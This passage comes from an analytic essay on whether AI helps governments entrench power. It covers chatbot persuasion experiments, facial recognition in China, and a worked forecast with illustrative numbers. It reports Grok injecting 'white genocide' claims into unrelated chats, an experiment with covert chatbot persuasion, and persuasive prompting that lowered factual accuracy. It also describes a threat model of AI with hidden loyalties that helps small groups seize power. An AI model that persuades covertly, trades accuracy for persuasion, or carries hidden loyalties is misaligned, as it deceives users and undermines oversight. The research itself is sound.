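A chatbot answers its user individually, as a friend on the phone does, but one company decides how it answers everybody. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, give the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In Edmond's model, a regime benefits when slanting many sources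 takes no more effort than slanting one, and a single instruction to a popular chatbot can slant millions of conversations.

Other uses of AI have little to do with conversation. Police use facial recognition to identify people in crowds, which is closer to phone interception than to radio.

| | Radio | Phones and social media | Chatbots | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Usually the government | Users, unless the government censors them | The developer, or whoever runs a copy | Usually the police |
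| Main political use | Persuasion | Coordination, informing, surveillance | Persuasion | Surveillance |
| How soon challengers get it | Seldom, unless they seize a transmitter or broadcast from abroad | About as soon as the government | Probably within a year | Seldom on a national scale |
| Whether a weak state can run it | Yes | It can license networks but seldom filter them | Small models, yes; the strongest, probably not | Seldom without foreign equipment |

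Chatbots resemble radio if a government controls the only ones its citizens can use, and the internet if citizens can choose among many. Citizens of most weak states use foreign chatbots, so the internet is the closer comparison there. Facial recognition favours the government more clearly, but only if the police can reach the people it identifies.

### How long a lead lasts

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and change the model. These open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service.

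Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap between open and closed models averaged four months from January 2026, or 8 points on its index of general ability. Across the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, open models trailed by four to six months on public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

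Even ten months is short compared with the years a government could keep its opponents off the radio. A downloaded model still needs electricity and chips, and serving the strongest models to millions of people takes a data centre. A weak state's government can rent one abroad, but so can an exiled opposition party, and the owner could refuse either.

Small AI models can be made as persuasive as much larger ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, write at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the small model's effect on opinions from about 6 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, which matched the August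 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model.

### What chatbots do to opinions and votes

These results come from three experiments in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with it before and after the chat. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

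Training a chatbot with ten times as much computing made it only 1.6 points more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to what the researchers knew about each person added less than half a point, so a government would gain little by giving a chatbot its files on citizens. Giving people many checkable claims worked better, but it reduced accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

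Chatbots moved voters less in a well-known contest. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that favoured one candidate. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections. Barring the Polish chatbots from citing facts reduced their effect by 78%. About a third of the American effect lasted a month.

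AI can also replace skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, to research their issues and compete against AI for cash prizes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The researchers then coached the debaters, and the AI's advantage over them disappeared when it had to write messages of human length at human speed.

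When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could strengthen actors who are already powerful, or the companies that build it, but that cheap access could also help activists compete with richer rivals.

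Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a chatbot that barely changes what people think of a government might still get them to act against it.

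In all these experiments people agreed to a persuasive conversation, usually for money. Velez and his co-authors tested persuasion that people had not agreed to. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

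| Treatment | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) | Effect on support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point (not significant) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never received an argument, although the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Most of the others got only a passing mention. The group also noticed the persuasion, rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it, which would lose a company customers. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot a restrained instruction, so a government willing to annoy people could do more, particularly if it had banned the alternatives.

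The effect of chatbots on an election would depend on their reach. By a rough calculation, if a tenth of voters had one open conversation with a chatbot just before a vote, and each conversation had the 21-point effect, the national result would move by about two points, a little less than the 2.9 points that Adena and colleagues attributed to Nazi radio in March 1933. If the effect faded as quickly as in the experiment with debaters, about 0.3 points would be left after five to ten months. The calculation ignores opponents' chatbots, which could cancel much of the effect.

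None of these experiments took place in a weak state or an autocracy. People who cannot get news elsewhere may be easier to persuade, as in the German districts that heard only one side on the radio. But they may also distrust anything with official backing.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on AI and a government's hold on power concerns surveillance. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. They identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies, such as the police, and companies that made facial-recognition AI. Their first equation, leaving out the controls, is:

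AI purchases next quarter = prefecture effect + quarter effect + β × unrest this quarter

A prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) with one standard deviation more unrest bought about 0.2 standard deviations more police AI in the next quarter. Purchases rose much more after unrest than before it, which suggests that officials were reacting to events.

Because unrest led to purchases, a simple comparison would have shown more unrest where the police had more AI. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. Thunder, rain and similar conditions changed the chance that a prefecture would have unrest when other parts of China did. The researchers tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

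In prefectures with an average stock of police AI, a standard increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. The effect was more than halved where police had bought large amounts of both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no difference.

Prefectures that buy police AI may also be better governed or have more effective police. In a placebo test, AI that banks, hospitals and schools bought did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather. Controlling for past police hiring barely changed the result. The estimate is still imprecise, and in some versions is significant only at the 10% level. Reporting bias could inflate it if police with better surveillance also deter people from talking to journalists.

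The study measures the effect in some prefectures relative to others, so it cannot show how much safer the national government became. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI. Still, the study is more relevant to entrenchment than the persuasion experiments are, because it concerns a government's ability to stop unrest.

Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs. AI therefore seems to have replaced some patrol officers, although making arrests still required people.

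### Surveillance and propaganda in other states

Governments without an AI industry can buy these systems. Beraja and colleagues found that companies that won police contracts after unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. Their data came partly from a bibliography of AI surveillance purchases that covers 75 countries. Uganda's police bought a camera network from the Chinese company Huawei and said they had used it to find people who took part in protests in November 2020. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iranian authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance of a Tehran university to check whether women were wearing headscarves.

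Both governments have police who can act on a match. A government that has lost half its territory can watch its capital but gains little elsewhere, because it is less able to act on a match there. Tips about rebels were similarly more useful to American troops in Iraq than they would be to most African armies. Cameras also need steady electricity and a database of faces. One Chinese contract required a system covering at least 30 million people, and many weak states do not have identity records for all their citizens.

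AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce. In 2025, AI-generated songs and videos praising Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who had seized power in Burkina Faso in 2022, spread on social media far beyond the country. His government did not control much of its territory at the time. It is unclear who made most of the songs and videos, and there is no good estimate of their effect on his support.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

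Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who study the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that AI could remove a much older limit on power, rulers' dependence on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Soldiers did refuse in Egypt, Bangladesh and Madagascar. Phones could help officers watch soldiers and radio could persuade them, but neither could replace them, so RTLM still needed men to carry out the killing.

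Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could let a small group take or keep power. A leader could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that governments and armies adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers make AI refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems.

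Automation can help a government withstand refusals by its soldiers even if it replaces only some of them. Suppose a government has 1,200 soldiers in its capital and needs 1,000 to clear the streets. If 30% refuse, only 840 are left and the government fails. If drones and automated surveillance do the work of 300 soldiers, it needs only 700 and can still succeed when just over 40% refuse.

However, the argument does not always favour the incumbent. Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned with people seizing power, and a general or a technology company could take it from a sitting president. After a successful coup, the new ruler would be harder to remove. AI could therefore make rulers more likely to lose power at first and less likely to lose it later.

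Another objection is that much of the work is physical. Guarding a bridge, collecting taxes at a market and arresting someone in a crowd would need reliable robots as well as software. The Chinese police data show a shift toward desk work but don't establish whether the remaining officers became easier to do without. Weak states would be slow to get such robots and would struggle to maintain them. But their armies are the most prone to coups, so their rulers have the most to gain from the robots.

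A ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would also come to depend on the AI and on the people who supply and maintain it. A foreign supplier could withdraw service or obey its own government first, and technicians at home could sabotage the system. The ruler would have to trust the AI to follow orders, since an unreliable system that controls weapons could threaten the ruler as well as the opposition. Officers who expect to be replaced would have a reason to move against the ruler before the change is complete.

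Rebels and plotters can also use AI to save labour, since an open-weight model that helps a ministry plan can help a rebel command plan. The government's advantage would come mostly from equipment that is hard to hide or buy, such as large numbers of armed robots.

Given these objections, AI is unlikely to replace most soldiers in a weak state within a few years. The objections are less convincing over a longer period or for a rich autocracy. No case in the tally bears on the argument directly, since none involved a technology that could do a soldier's job.

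### A worked forecast

Suppose the question is whether, over the next ten years, AI will move politics in a typical weak state in the direction its government wants. Every number below is illustrative, including those based on the tally.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Incumbents gained in 38% of the scored studies, so the starting odds that they will gain from AI are 0.38/0.62, or about 0.6. A forecaster multiplies these odds by a factor for each known feature of AI. The factor is the share of incumbents' gains that had the feature, divided by the share of challengers' gains that had it.

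The tally gives a rough estimate of the factor by which to multiply the odds that incumbents gain, depending on who controls the content. The government or its allies controlled the content in three of the six cases where incumbents gained and in none of the ten where challengers gained. The zero would make the factor infinite, so the calculation adds one imaginary case with government control and one without it to each group. The shares with government control become 4/8 and 1/12, which gives a factor of 6. The shares without it are 4/8 and 11/12, which gives a factor of about 0.55.

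A government has perhaps a one in four chance of controlling the AI its citizens use. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by that chance, is still 38%, so the central factor for control is 1.

The factor for replaced labour is a guess. It is 1.5 in the central case, 3 if machines can do much of the work of the police and army, and 0.8 if AI mainly helps plotters and rebels. The central forecast is then odds of 0.6 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.9, or a 47% chance. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

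| Assumption | Low and high values | Illustrative forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share from the tally | 25% and 50% | 33% to 60% | 27 points |
| Factor for control | 0.55 and 6 | 33% to 84% | 51 points |
| Factor for replaced labour | 0.8 and 3 | 32% to 64% | 32 points |

Control changes the forecast most, but its factor is based on three cases, two of which are Rwandan studies that did not measure support for the government. Without those two, the factor falls from 6 to 4 and the top of the forecast range falls from 84% to 78%. The tally is also less certain than it appears in the table. Its rough 95% range of 18% to 62% would give forecasts from 25% to 71%, so the starting share matters about as much as control.

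The factors are probably related as well. A government that controls its citizens' chatbots is more likely to be able to automate its police, so multiplying both high values counts some of the same evidence twice. The result, 92%, is too high.

A gain in the tally need not keep a government in office, so a forecast about entrenchment must also estimate how AI changes the risk of losing power. Suppose rulers in a weak state normally have a 5% chance of losing power each year, which lies between the rates that Geddes and her co-authors found for monarchies and for military regimes. Suppose also that AI lowers this to 4% if it helps the government and raises it to 6% if it hurts. The forecast treats replaced labour separately, as a chance that machines do enough of the army's work to cut the yearly risk to 1%.

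| Illustrative scenario | Chance of staying in power for ten years |
|---|---|
| No AI | 60% |
| AI, central assumption about control | 59% |
| AI that the government does not control | 57% |
| AI that the government controls | 64% |
| Central assumption, plus a 10% chance of replaced labour | 62% |
| Central assumption, plus a 30% chance of replaced labour | 68% |

Who controls the content changes the president's odds of lasting ten years by about seven points, because the assumed effects on yearly risk are small. Machines replacing labour matters more if a forecaster puts its chance above about one in five. Whether that helps or hurts the president depends on whom the machines obey. If they obeyed a plotting general and raised the president's yearly risk of losing power to 10%, the same 30% chance of replacement would reduce the president's odds of lasting ten years from 59% to about 51%.
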